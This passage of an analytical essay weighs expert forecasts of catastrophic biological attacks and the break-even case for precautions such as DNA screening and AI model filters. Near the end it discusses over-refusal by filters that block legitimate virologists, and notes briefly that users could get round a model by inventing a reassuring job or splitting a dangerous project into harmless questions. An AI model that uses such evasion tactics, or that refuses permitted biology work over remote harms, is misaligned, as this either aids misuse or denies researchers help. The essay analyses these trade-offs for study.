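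Several high forecasts for attacks that did not happen are stronger evidence of overestimation than one. Lugar also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks within ten years, and the mean answers were 29.2%, 30.5% and 39.8%. If these three risks and the biological risk were independent and the means were right, the chance of no attack was 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602, or 20%. Adding the 2015 panel's forecast lowers it to 8.5%. The risks were probably not independent, since the same few groups might have attempted several of these attacks, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Still, the results suggest that panels of security experts have tended to overestimate the risk of such attacks.

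Even this score depends on which attacks count, because Lugar did not tell his experts how many deaths were "numerous". Booker and colleagues count no attack of any of the four kinds since 2005, so they evidently exclude the chlorine bombings in Iraq in 2006 and 2007.

### The Johns Hopkins critique

Booker and colleagues, in work published by Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, conclude that Lugar's experts predicted poorly because so few answered at or near zero. That is too harsh for the biological question alone. Booker and colleagues calculate that the average answer implied a 72% chance of no biological attack in the decade, and an expert who gives an attack a 20% chance is not necessarily wrong if none occurs.

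Their criticisms of the survey itself are more convincing. Lugar chose people he or his staff knew, so the results cannot represent the profession. He did not ask them to explain their numbers or give a range. His report put every answer above 0% and below 10% into one group, which hides the difference between 5% and 0.001%. Almost all the probabilities now debated for catastrophic attacks would fall in that group.

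Many of his experts also seem to have answered exactly 50%. Across the questions about attacks, about 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the ranges on either side. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and averaging in such answers as if they were real estimates makes the mean too high for a rare event.

Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons, and a staff member later recalled that the report stressed the risk percentages because they would attract the press. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited the survey, and 105 of them used or repeated it without rejecting its methods. Of the 94 that quoted specific figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the experts had disagreed.

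### Who predicted the laboratory trial

Predictions about related events that happen sooner provide some evidence of who is good at forecasting epidemics, which would otherwise take centuries to learn. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one such test in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, 77 people predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

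| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. With only 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups, the differences were not statistically significant, although the order held in more than three-quarters of resamples of the answers.

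The superforecasters seem to have been the most accurate because they knew how often beginners fail. Their forecast for people without AI was almost right, but they were no better than the virologists at predicting the effect of AI, which is what regulators most want to know. Their median forecast doubled from 8% to 16% with AI, while the virologists' rose by only a third. Every group of forecasters expected AI to help, but the people who had it did slightly worse than those who didn't.

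Forecasters had made the opposite mistake about written tests, underestimating AI. In the 2025 study, most superforecasters and experts thought that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Since the same kinds of people overestimated AI in the laboratory, anyone correcting their estimates for a general tendency to exaggerate or to be complacent will find evidence for both.

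According to the 2025 panel's forecasts, AI's early success on the virology test should have raised the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet the 77 people who predicted the trial's results some months later still gave a median of 0.3%. They may not have thought the test was very informative. The 2025 panel may also have assumed that AI able to pass the test would have improved in many other ways, but AI passed early, without most of those improvements. A conditional forecast such as the 1.5% can therefore be out of date by the time its condition is met.

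#### How the forecasts narrowed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results, saw one another's predictions and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept theirs the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The gap between the more and less cautious answers also became much narrower.

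In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the group covered a 200-fold range. Shared evidence probably reduced the disagreement later, but people may also have moved towards the group simply because they could see its estimates. Parry and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Reading the draft of Righetti's model before giving their own figures may have influenced its reviewers in the same way.

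Knowledge of laboratory work explains little of the disagreement. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18% for the outbreak, not far below the others, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Since they agreed fairly well about what novices can do, this seventyfold range must come mainly from disagreement about other things, such as how many people would try or what would happen after a release.

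Forecasters agreed that skill matters. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The 2025 panel had given a similar estimate, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Both groups thought a very large gain in skill would multiply the risk by about four, so they evidently believed that something other than skill also prevents epidemics.

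After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. A repeat with current models would show whether they had overcorrected.

### Different events under one name

Experts' probabilities depend heavily on the size of the event they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows this within a single panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Someone quoting the first figure could seem to disagree sharply with someone quoting the second, even though the same panel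 gave both.

The superforecasters on this panel gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did. So superforecasters do not always give lower estimates of risk than experts, even though their probability of extinction was much lower in the 2022 tournament. They may expect many smaller disasters but doubt that disasters grow to the most extreme size.

Definitions also get lost when other people repeat a figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the survey of 272 specialists as giving a one-in-five risk that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". In the survey, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, large enough financial losses or the collapse of democratic norms. Two specialists who both answered 20% may therefore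 have had different outcomes in mind, such as a plague and a stolen election.

The 12% that InternetUA reported for dangerous AI capabilities came from the same survey. That figure applies if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, the specialists' mean was 21.5%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw them separately could think that two groups of researchers disagreed.

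Estimates of epidemic risk also define the event differently. The 0.3% covers accidents as well as attacks, and states as well as individuals. The trial's forecasters answered a version that also counted any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, whatever its death toll. Righetti's 0.15% covers only deliberate epidemics started by lone actors, but its threshold is just 10,000 deaths. The two figures alone therefore don't show whether Righetti was more or less worried than the panel. Ord's 1 in 30 is more than 270 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but it also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation.

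Some of the differences come from whether a study reports the median or the mean. Suppose 99 experts give a probability of 0.1% and one gives 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.6%, six times as high because of one person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians and the survey of AI specialists reports means, so the survey would look more alarming even if the individual answers were identical. An official who needs an expected loss has some reason to prefer the mean, because the one worried expert might be right. But then finding out whether that expert had a reason for saying 50% becomes very important.

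### Different comparison cases

In the 2022 tournament, the teams wrote down their reasoning on some of the biological questions, and Williams reports that they disagreed about what to count. One forecaster might include only confirmed attacks, while another would add suspected and attempted ones, or cases in which someone would have used a biological weapon if one had been available. They also disagreed about laboratory accidents, where some wanted to count near misses.

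Most forecasters counted only events that would have met the exact terms of the question, which gave them a base rate of zero for most kinds of biological attack. The exception was an attack by a state with at least 1,000 deaths, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. A forecaster who starts from zero has to get the final number from somewhere else and cannot check it against the historical record.

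The teams had more evidence on natural epidemics, and their estimates were closer together. Most put the historical rate of epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. The typical forecaster then lowered that estimate, reasoning that vaccines, antibiotics and better public health had reduced the danger. Others cited air travel and ageing populations as reasons to raise it.

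The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists, but very different estimates for the total risk. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate to its parts. The experts might also have been thinking of a route that the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. If the first explanation is right, asking people to add up their own numbers might remove much of the 84-fold gap.

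### Optimists, pessimists and pragmatists

The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz noticed that people who drew on the same few cases of CBRN terrorism reached very different conclusions, and he sorted them into three schools. Optimists, such as Leitenberg, Mueller and Jenkins, consider a mass-casualty attack very unlikely. Pessimists, such as Graham Allison and Richard Danzig, consider the threat grave. Pragmatists fall in between. Koblentz presented the schools as simplified types, and some people have moved between them. The terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman had been an optimist and Jessica Stern a pessimist before both became pragmatists.

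Koblentz attributed part of the disagreement to mental shortcuts that mislead experts as well as the public. Several of these raise estimates. People judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and a film or novel can help them do so. President Bill Clinton's worry about bioterrorism grew after he read Richard Preston's thriller on the subject, *The Cobra Event*. A detailed story also seems more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a long plan will work. If a plot has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it has only a 21% chance of succeeding overall.

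Other shortcuts push estimates down. An event that nobody remembers is hard to picture, so it feels impossible. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If 100 independent plots each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Experts with the same facts can therefore overestimate the risk by focusing on one frightening plot, or underestimate it by dismissing plots one at a time.

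Once experts adopt a school of thought, they tend to read new evidence as support for it. For example, optimists can stress that Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to make biological weapons failed, while pessimists can stress that the cult tried. Overconfidence then makes each side's range of probabilities too narrow.

A list of biases cannot show which school is right, since members of each can use it against the others. Evidence about forecasting in general is slightly more useful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts' predictions over many years and found that those who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big idea. This is a reason to doubt the most committed optimists and pessimists alike. But Tetlock's experts predicted events such as elections and wars, where mistakes soon become obvious, and people who forecast biological catastrophes get almost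 no such correction.

### Profession and incentives

An expert's field seems to affect their estimate, as in the contrast Olvera found between AI researchers and biosecurity practitioners. Profession may also explain why the virologists forecast the Active Site trial poorly, expecting novices to succeed far more often than they did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about habitual skills could account for this error, since people who no longer notice what they know will forget that a beginner lacks it.

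Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers to the questions about attacks in Lugar's survey, the best known of its kind, and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. Age and experience might explain some of the rest, but Lugar's office published the experts' names without saying who gave which answer. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the diplomats gave higher probabilities than the scientists, or whether the answers varied with age.

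In 2005 the journalist Carl Bialik wrote that weapons experts are biased towards overstating risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and helps them get funding. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued that even without self-interest, a panel of experts will be more worried than equally well-informed people who chose other work, because people who worry about threats to national security are the most likely to make a career of studying them.

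Huemer's selection effect probably influenced the 2022 tournament, given how the organisers found their experts. It also fits the overestimates in Lugar's survey. But it cannot explain why superforecasters, who have no career in the field to protect, gave roughly the same answers as the experts in 2025. Incentives can also favour low estimates, as they do for a biologist whose research might face new restrictions or an AI company that wants to release a model.

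Experts' public statements may also differ from what they do. After 11 September 2001, some terrorism researchers complained that their field had been obsessed with unconventional weapons and had missed simpler threats. Stover (2011), in *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*, hypothesized that they were right but found that only the rhetoric had perhaps approached obsession, while research topics, government policies and intelligence priorities had not. The experts' speeches therefore made them seem more alarmed than their work suggested.

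### Evidence that some people cannot see

Some experts may have seen intelligence about plots that others have not, which could justify a difference of opinion. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, and none of the surveys compares people who have access to secret reports with people who do not. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the widest gaps, because forecasters who all received the same public information about the Active Site trial still differed 200-fold in their first answers.

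Researchers also withhold information on purpose. The 2022 tournament's organisers kept the questions about catastrophic and engineered pandemics out of the main event because they feared that a written discussion might give somebody harmful ideas. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys without explaining their answers. The tournament was meant to test whether argument could bring people's views closer together, but participants could not argue about these questions, so it is unsurprising that the 84-fold gap remained. Without written explanations, nobody can examine the reasons behind either figure.

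The caution was reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a careful judgement from a guess, as does Righetti's withheld reasoning. An organiser could reduce the problem by letting a small group of trusted specialists discuss the dangerous details privately and then publish how far their estimates moved.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the British astronomer Martin Rees and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on whether a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties. Rees predicted that one would. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Rees had argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about both terrorist groups and "individual weirdos"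 with the outlook of people who write computer viruses.

Covid-19 easily reached the required number of casualties, so the bet came to depend on where the virus came from. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Shortly before the deadline, Ridley reported that none had done so. Unless two of them changed position in the last few weeks, Pinker won.

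Pinker did not think that this made him right about the virus. He told Ridley that he remained uncertain but put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. Rees also thought a leak had become more likely than not, so by the end they largely agreed about the event and differed only over who would win the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, however, reports that superforecasters polled again in 2026 still favoured a natural origin.

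Rees and Pinker named an event, a number and a date, as critics of vague forecasts recommend. Millions of people then died in the period they had chosen, yet they still could not tell from the outcome which of them had been right. Even proof of a leak would have been weak evidence about the risk from lone individuals that Rees described, because the suspected culprits were professional scientists who had meant no harm.

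## Choosing precautions when the probability is disputed

Even a pandemic could not settle the bet between Rees and Pinker, so officials cannot expect to learn whose probability is right before they have to act. But often they don't need to know. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to judge whether rain is likely enough to justify carrying it, so people who put the chance at 40% and at 80% may both take one.

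### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates the break-even probability, which is how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose an alarm costs a shopkeeper $200 a year and would prevent a $50,000 burglary. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of a burglary is above 200/50,000, or 0.4%. An insurer who puts the chance at 1% and a police officer who puts it at 5% can both recommend the alarm without settling their disagreement.

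For biological attacks, a starting point is the median yearly risk of 1.25% that experts gave in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, for a future in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models hard to trick and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent:

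(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year

Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per life. At that value, preventing 850 deaths a year justifies spending up to about $7.1 billion a year. If both probabilities are ten times lower, the safeguards prevent 85 deaths a year, which justifies spending up to about $710 million a year. The same limit applies if the survey's scenario has only a one-in-ten chance of coming true and the safeguards achieve nothing otherwise.

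An official who knows the cost can work backwards. In the survey, the safeguards removed 68% of the risk. If they always removed that share, the break-even probabilities would be:

| Yearly cost of the safeguards | Deaths they must prevent each year | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12 | 0.018% |
| $1 billion | 120 | 0.18% |
| $7 billion | 840 | 1.2% |
| $20 billion | 2,400 | 3.5% |

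People whose estimates range from 0.2% to 1.5% should all accept the safeguards at $1 billion a year and all reject them at $20 billion. They would need to settle their dispute only if the cost fell between those figures.

The 68% is also open to dispute. It comes from a scenario in which AI has already made the work much easier, so safeguards on AI have a lot of risk to remove. If AI adds little, the same safeguards might remove only a tenth of a 0.3% risk, which would prevent 30 deaths a year and justify spending $250 million. The survey's scenario also required the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. The estimated cost must therefore include what people lose by giving up downloadable models, which could be far more than the cost of screening DNA orders.

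Some critics compare whole budgets instead. *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, an E-International Relations essay defending American spending on biodefence, describes how Klotz compared government spending with the expected deaths from biological attacks, pandemics and endemic diseases. Biodefence received more money than its share of the expected deaths seemed to warrant. The essay replies that a count of deaths leaves out economic damage, that attackers look for ways around defences, and that one success could encourage more attempts. These are reasons to spend more on biodefence than its share of deaths suggests, but they don't show how much more. Klotz's comparison can also miss neglected measures that are good value, even within a budget that is too large overall. A break-even calculation for each measure can identify them.

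### The reasonable worst case

A break-even calculation needs a figure for the harm, and a planner can always imagine a larger one. The British government limits this in its National Risk Register, a public list of serious emergencies the country might face. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its impact and likelihood. Hospital planners can use the impact to work out how many beds they would need, and ministers can use the likelihood to decide which emergencies to fund first.

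The expected loss from a severe attack is its death toll multiplied by its own probability, but readers can easily use the probability of a different event by mistake. Suppose planners put the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people at 0.1%, and the yearly chance of any biological attack, most likely a small one, at 20%. The expected loss from the severe attack is 100 lives a year. Someone who multiplies its death toll by 20% instead gets 20,000, which is 200 times too high.

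Righetti thought that the AI scenario in the six-parameter model would move lone-actor epidemics into a more concerning category on a risk register like Britain's. That change of category is easier to defend than the model's exact figures, because each category covers a range of probabilities.

Governments have not agreed on how plausible a worst case must be. In May 2008, experts from eight countries met in Albuquerque to compare their bioterrorism assessments. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2008), the American research centre that ran the meeting, every country began with scenarios. Some used only a worst case, some required the worst case to be at least somewhat plausible, and others covered the full range of possible attacks. Most participants were more comfortable estimating consequences than likelihood. Many called estimating likelihood the hardest part of the work, and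 participants often asked intelligence specialists for help with it.

Australia's assessment shows how much likelihood can change a ranking of threats. Of the materials that terrorists might use, its officials ranked the ingredients of home-made explosives first, biological and radiological materials near the bottom, and nuclear materials last. A ranking by worst outcome alone would probably have put nuclear materials near the top. But the Australians, too, found the threat hard to discuss, and their presenter called it a "black box". Outsiders could therefore see that likelihood had changed the order but could not check the judgement behind it.

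### How AI companies draw their lines

AI companies face the same choice when they decide which model abilities need extra protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

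OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not include a probability, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would count as severe whether it was expected once a decade or once in a million years. Righetti compared the definition with an average loss of about $100 billion a year, but that average combines many years without an epidemic and a few with enormous losses.

OpenAI limits this worst-case reasoning with other conditions. Before it tracks a capability closely, it must be able to identify a plausible way the capability could cause severe harm and to measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause in the same way, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology, the company requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.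 It accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, so a base rate of zero is not enough to justify a release. Likelihood matters again when the company judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Because that phrase sets no numerical threshold, people can accept it without noticing that they disagree about the risk.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that companies state their safety thresholds as expected harm, calculated by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Companies would then adjust the result for how they release the model, since a model that anyone can download may expose the public to more risk than one behind a monitored service. The proposal works tolerably for computer crime, but the evidence on biology is too thin to support a number. For biology, companies have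 to describe what a model can do for now, without calculating the expected harm.

The choice of outcome also varies. A California law described in the same proposal requires companies to address risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The anthrax letters killed or seriously sickened 22 people, so their casualties alone would not have reached California's threshold or OpenAI's.

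### Acting before the evidence is in

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it knew to be necessary. Its rules required these safeguards for any model that might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unless the company had established that the model fell well short of that ability. It had established this for the previous model but had not yet reached a conclusion about Opus 4, and it chose to act as though Opus 4 could give such help.

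In this case, uncertainty led to more protection, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it depended on them. It aimed the new filters at long chains of help with weapons work rather than at single facts that are already easy to find. It admitted that the filters might still block some legitimate questions, and said it could relax them if the model proved less capable than feared.

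Gardiner's argument for maximin fits this decision fairly well because the probabilities were unreliable, the worst outcome was unacceptable, and the precaution was narrow and reversible. Minimizing expected loss could also justify the precaution if the filters imposed little burden, so we cannot tell from the decision which rule the company was following. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes a plan to maintain or improve the same protections. A reversible precaution may therefore last for years, and its burden should be counted over that whole period.

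Anthropic also concedes in the policy that one company's caution may achieve little if its competitors do not follow. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

In November 2026, Anthropic took a more burdensome precaution. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A filter affects people who ask about dangerous biology, but a pause delays the next model for everybody, including people who would use it to write software or translate letters. A pause therefore needs a larger reduction in risk to justify it, although reductions in risks other than biological ones also count.

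### A million people with the same question

Both ways of reasoning can be applied to a single request to an AI model. A person who asks about a virus is almost certainly harmless, but the model usually cannot check. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message. Because the model would give similar answers to all of them, its reply works like a policy.

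According to the document, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefit to everyone else would be large.

The comparison takes one line of arithmetic. If *q* is the share of users who would misuse an answer, *b* the benefit to each honest user and *h* the expected harm from each misuse, answering does more good than harm when:

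(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *h*

The harm should include only what the answer adds to what a person could have found elsewhere. At $8.3 million per life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $830 billion. The table uses invented figures to apply this to a million requests of three kinds.

| Request | Benefit per honest user | Misusers per million | Expected harm per misuser | Total benefit | Total harm |
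|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which household chemicals are unsafe to mix | $1 | 1,000 | $100 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| A textbook question about how viruses spread | $10 | 1 | $83,000 | $10 million | $83,000 |
| Expert help with making a dangerous virus | $1,000 | 1 | $8.3 billion | $1 billion | $8.3 billion |

The textbook answer is assumed to raise the misuser's chance of causing the epidemic by one in ten million, and the expert help by one in 100. Answering the first two requests is clearly right. Refusing the expert help is better, even though it disappoints 999,999 honest people for each misuser it stops. Refusal would remain better unless fewer than about one in eight million people asking were misusers.

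Anthropic likewise does not want Claude to give real help towards a biological weapon, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research. It thinks Claude can probably answer safety questions about household chemicals, because the information is useful and easy to find, and treating everyone who asks as a suspect would insult the honest majority.

The result for expert help depends on how much that help raises the misuser's chance of success, which nobody has measured. If the increase were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the total harm would be $830 million, slightly less than the benefit, and the model should answer. A model that redid the calculation in every conversation would also be easy to manipulate, since a malicious user could invent a reassuring job or split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic therefore makes refusing to help create biological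 weapons a fixed rule that no instruction can change. Expected loss can justify adopting such a rule, but the model then applies it without repeating the calculation.

The company could also change the numbers in this calculation by exempting trusted users from the filters, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows. If nine-tenths of the honest researchers in the example could get help that way, refusing everyone else would cost about $100 million instead of $1 billion, and refusal would be the better choice even at the lower estimate of harm. However, the checks on trusted users could miss someone dangerous, as they would have missed the man who apparently sent the anthrax letters.

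### Whether such numbers should guide policy

All these calculations use probabilities that somebody had to guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on such guesses. Their subject is human extinction caused by AI, but much of the argument would apply to epidemics.

One way to justify a probability is to use a record of similar cases, as an insurer does, but extinction by AI has no such record. Another is to combine records with a theory. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from a record of small ones and a physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while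 a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A forecaster's good track record does not settle a dispute over a very small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and otherwise reports the true probability. The second forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet this hardly affects the score, because such small probabilities make up a tiny part of the test. An examiner would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster by the Brier score.

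Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability estimate without an explanation does not provide one. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly, as government restrictions on models that anyone can download would. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so they do not object in principle to a developer using one to design its filters.

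Biological misuse is a less extreme case than extinction by AI because analysts have a record of plots, a longer record of natural epidemics and a laboratory trial with novices. They can use each of these to identify bad estimates of some part of the probability of a catastrophic attack, though none gives the probability itself. The objection still applies fully to the parts without such evidence, especially how many capable people would try.

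One reply is that officials who refuse to use a probability still have to make the decision. An official who declines to spend $100 million a year on screening DNA orders is acting as if the risk were below the break-even level, whether or not she names a figure. Uncertainty also does not favour inaction, since someone who says that nobody can estimate the risk cannot also say that it is low. Break-even analysis requires only a judgement that the risk is above or below some level, which people can sometimes make with confidence even when they could not defend an exact number.

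Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe has to specify which safeguards are in place. An official needs to know how much each safeguard lowers the risk, which is more useful than the overall probability but no easier to check.

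These replies show that the method still works for cheap precautions. They help much less when credible estimates lie on both sides of the break-even level, because the official must again choose whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that she owes the public more than a median estimate in that case. She should at least be able to explain which assumption puts the risk above the break-even level and what evidence would change her mind.

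### Pascal's mugging

Relying on expected loss can also lead to bad decisions when the harm is vast and the probability tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives. If the listener thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected gain is 1,000 lives, so by this reasoning he should hand over the money. If he is more doubtful, the stranger can promise to save more lives. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven was reason enough to believe in God.

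The same trick works with biology. Someone could claim that a textbook answer has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of causing human extinction, which would prevent 100 quadrillion future lives. The expected loss would be 100 lives, worth $830 million at the earlier rate. No answer to a student's question could be worth that much, so by this reasoning the model should refuse to teach biology at all.

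Most people take this as proof that the reasoning is flawed. A common explanation is that the one-in-a-quadrillion figure has no basis. As with Ord and colleagues' pencil, the opposite outcome seems just as likely, since the same answer might inspire a student who one day prevents an extinction. OpenAI's requirement of a plausible causal route and the British limit to reasonable scenarios both exclude such stories by ruling out some outcomes altogether, which someone who strictly followed expected loss would not do.

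The survey's yearly chance of 1.25%, by contrast, is well within the range that people insure against. The request for expert help has only a one-in-100-million chance of leading to the epidemic, which makes it look more like a mugging, but a company that answers a million such requests runs a risk of about 1%. Likewise, a driver who wears a seat belt on a short journey is guarding against a tiny chance of a crash, and nobody thinks she has been tricked, because she and millions of others make such journeys every day.

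Break-even analysis gives less guidance as the imagined harm grows. If an attack could kill all eight billion people alive, safeguards costing $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly risk by one in 66 million, but nobody could tell whether they did. An advocate could therefore defend almost any precaution by pointing to extinction, and critics could not refute the claim. Officials who want the method to distinguish good precautions from bad should first apply it to harms for which there is some evidence, such as an epidemic on the scale of past ones.

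### The burden on legitimate biology

Restrictions on dangerous biology fall almost entirely on harmless people because the base rate of misuse is so low. Suppose a filter catches 99% of misusers and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of honest users. If one user in a million is a misuser, the filter will block about 1,000 honest people for every misuser it catches. Any realistic filter would also block far more honest people than misusers.

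The filter can be worthwhile even if a high proportion of its alarms are false. If each wrongly blocked user loses $50 worth of time, the 1,000 mistakes cost $50,000. Stopping the misuser is worth that if the blocked help would have raised the chance of the epidemic by more than about one in 17 million. But this calculation overstates the case for the filter because it assumes the mistakes are spread evenly among users. In practice, the filter would repeatedly refuse the same virologists and vaccine researchers, whose work does the most to protect everyone else.

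Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and lists refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms among the faults to avoid. It also says that Claude is not the last line of defence, since Anthropic and its customers have their own safeguards. These safeguards lower the expected harm from any one mistaken answer, so Claude can answer more borderline questions.

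The largest harm that restrictions could do is to slow medical progress. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If slower progress raised that number by one in 70,000, about 850 more people would die each year, as many as the safeguards in the survey would save. If the risk is ten times lower, an increase of one in 700,000 would cancel out the benefit. Nobody has measured an effect that small, and it would be hard to detect if it existed.

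Defenders of restrictions can reply that a narrow filter and a check on DNA customers probably do not slow medicine even this much, because most biology does not involve the blocked material. That is plausible for those two measures, but much less plausible for a model that refuses every advanced question in biology. A government that proposed such a model would have to show that it would save more lives than would be lost to delay.

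### Precautions that suit both ways of reasoning

People who trust the historical record and people who plan for the worst can support the same precaution if it is cheap, narrow and useful even without an attack. Preparation for epidemics is the clearest case. Quicker detection of outbreaks, spare hospital capacity and faster vaccine production would save lives in a natural epidemic, so their value does not depend on how many people want to start one. They would also limit the toll of an attack that got past every other safeguard. Guerra, who favours layered defences, also suggests that a rapid response to outbreaks may deter attackers. Even Klotz's criticism of biodefence budgets supports this kind of spending, because he thought too little money was going to pandemics and endemic diseases.

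Screening DNA orders comes next. It has few uses apart from preventing misuse and accidents, but its break-even probability is low if it causes only paperwork and short delays. Narrow filters on AI models are similar, provided that researchers blocked by mistake can get access quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept measures like these without trusting any forecast, since they favour policies that do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

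Both sides also have reason to pay for better evidence. If half of the novices succeeded in a repeat of the Active Site trial, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise by one percentage point. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that increase means 1,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $8.3 billion. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would cost a tiny fraction of that, and a reassuring result could spare biologists unnecessary restrictions.

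People are much less likely to agree on whether companies should be free to publish their most capable models for anyone to download. One reason to wait when the risk is uncertain is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, while a government can lift a restriction later. But waiting also does permanent harm to researchers who cannot afford the alternatives and to patients who might have benefited from their work. The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that the most advanced models stayed closed, so anyone who uses the $7.1 billion to defend the safeguards has to subtract the losses from keeping those models closed.
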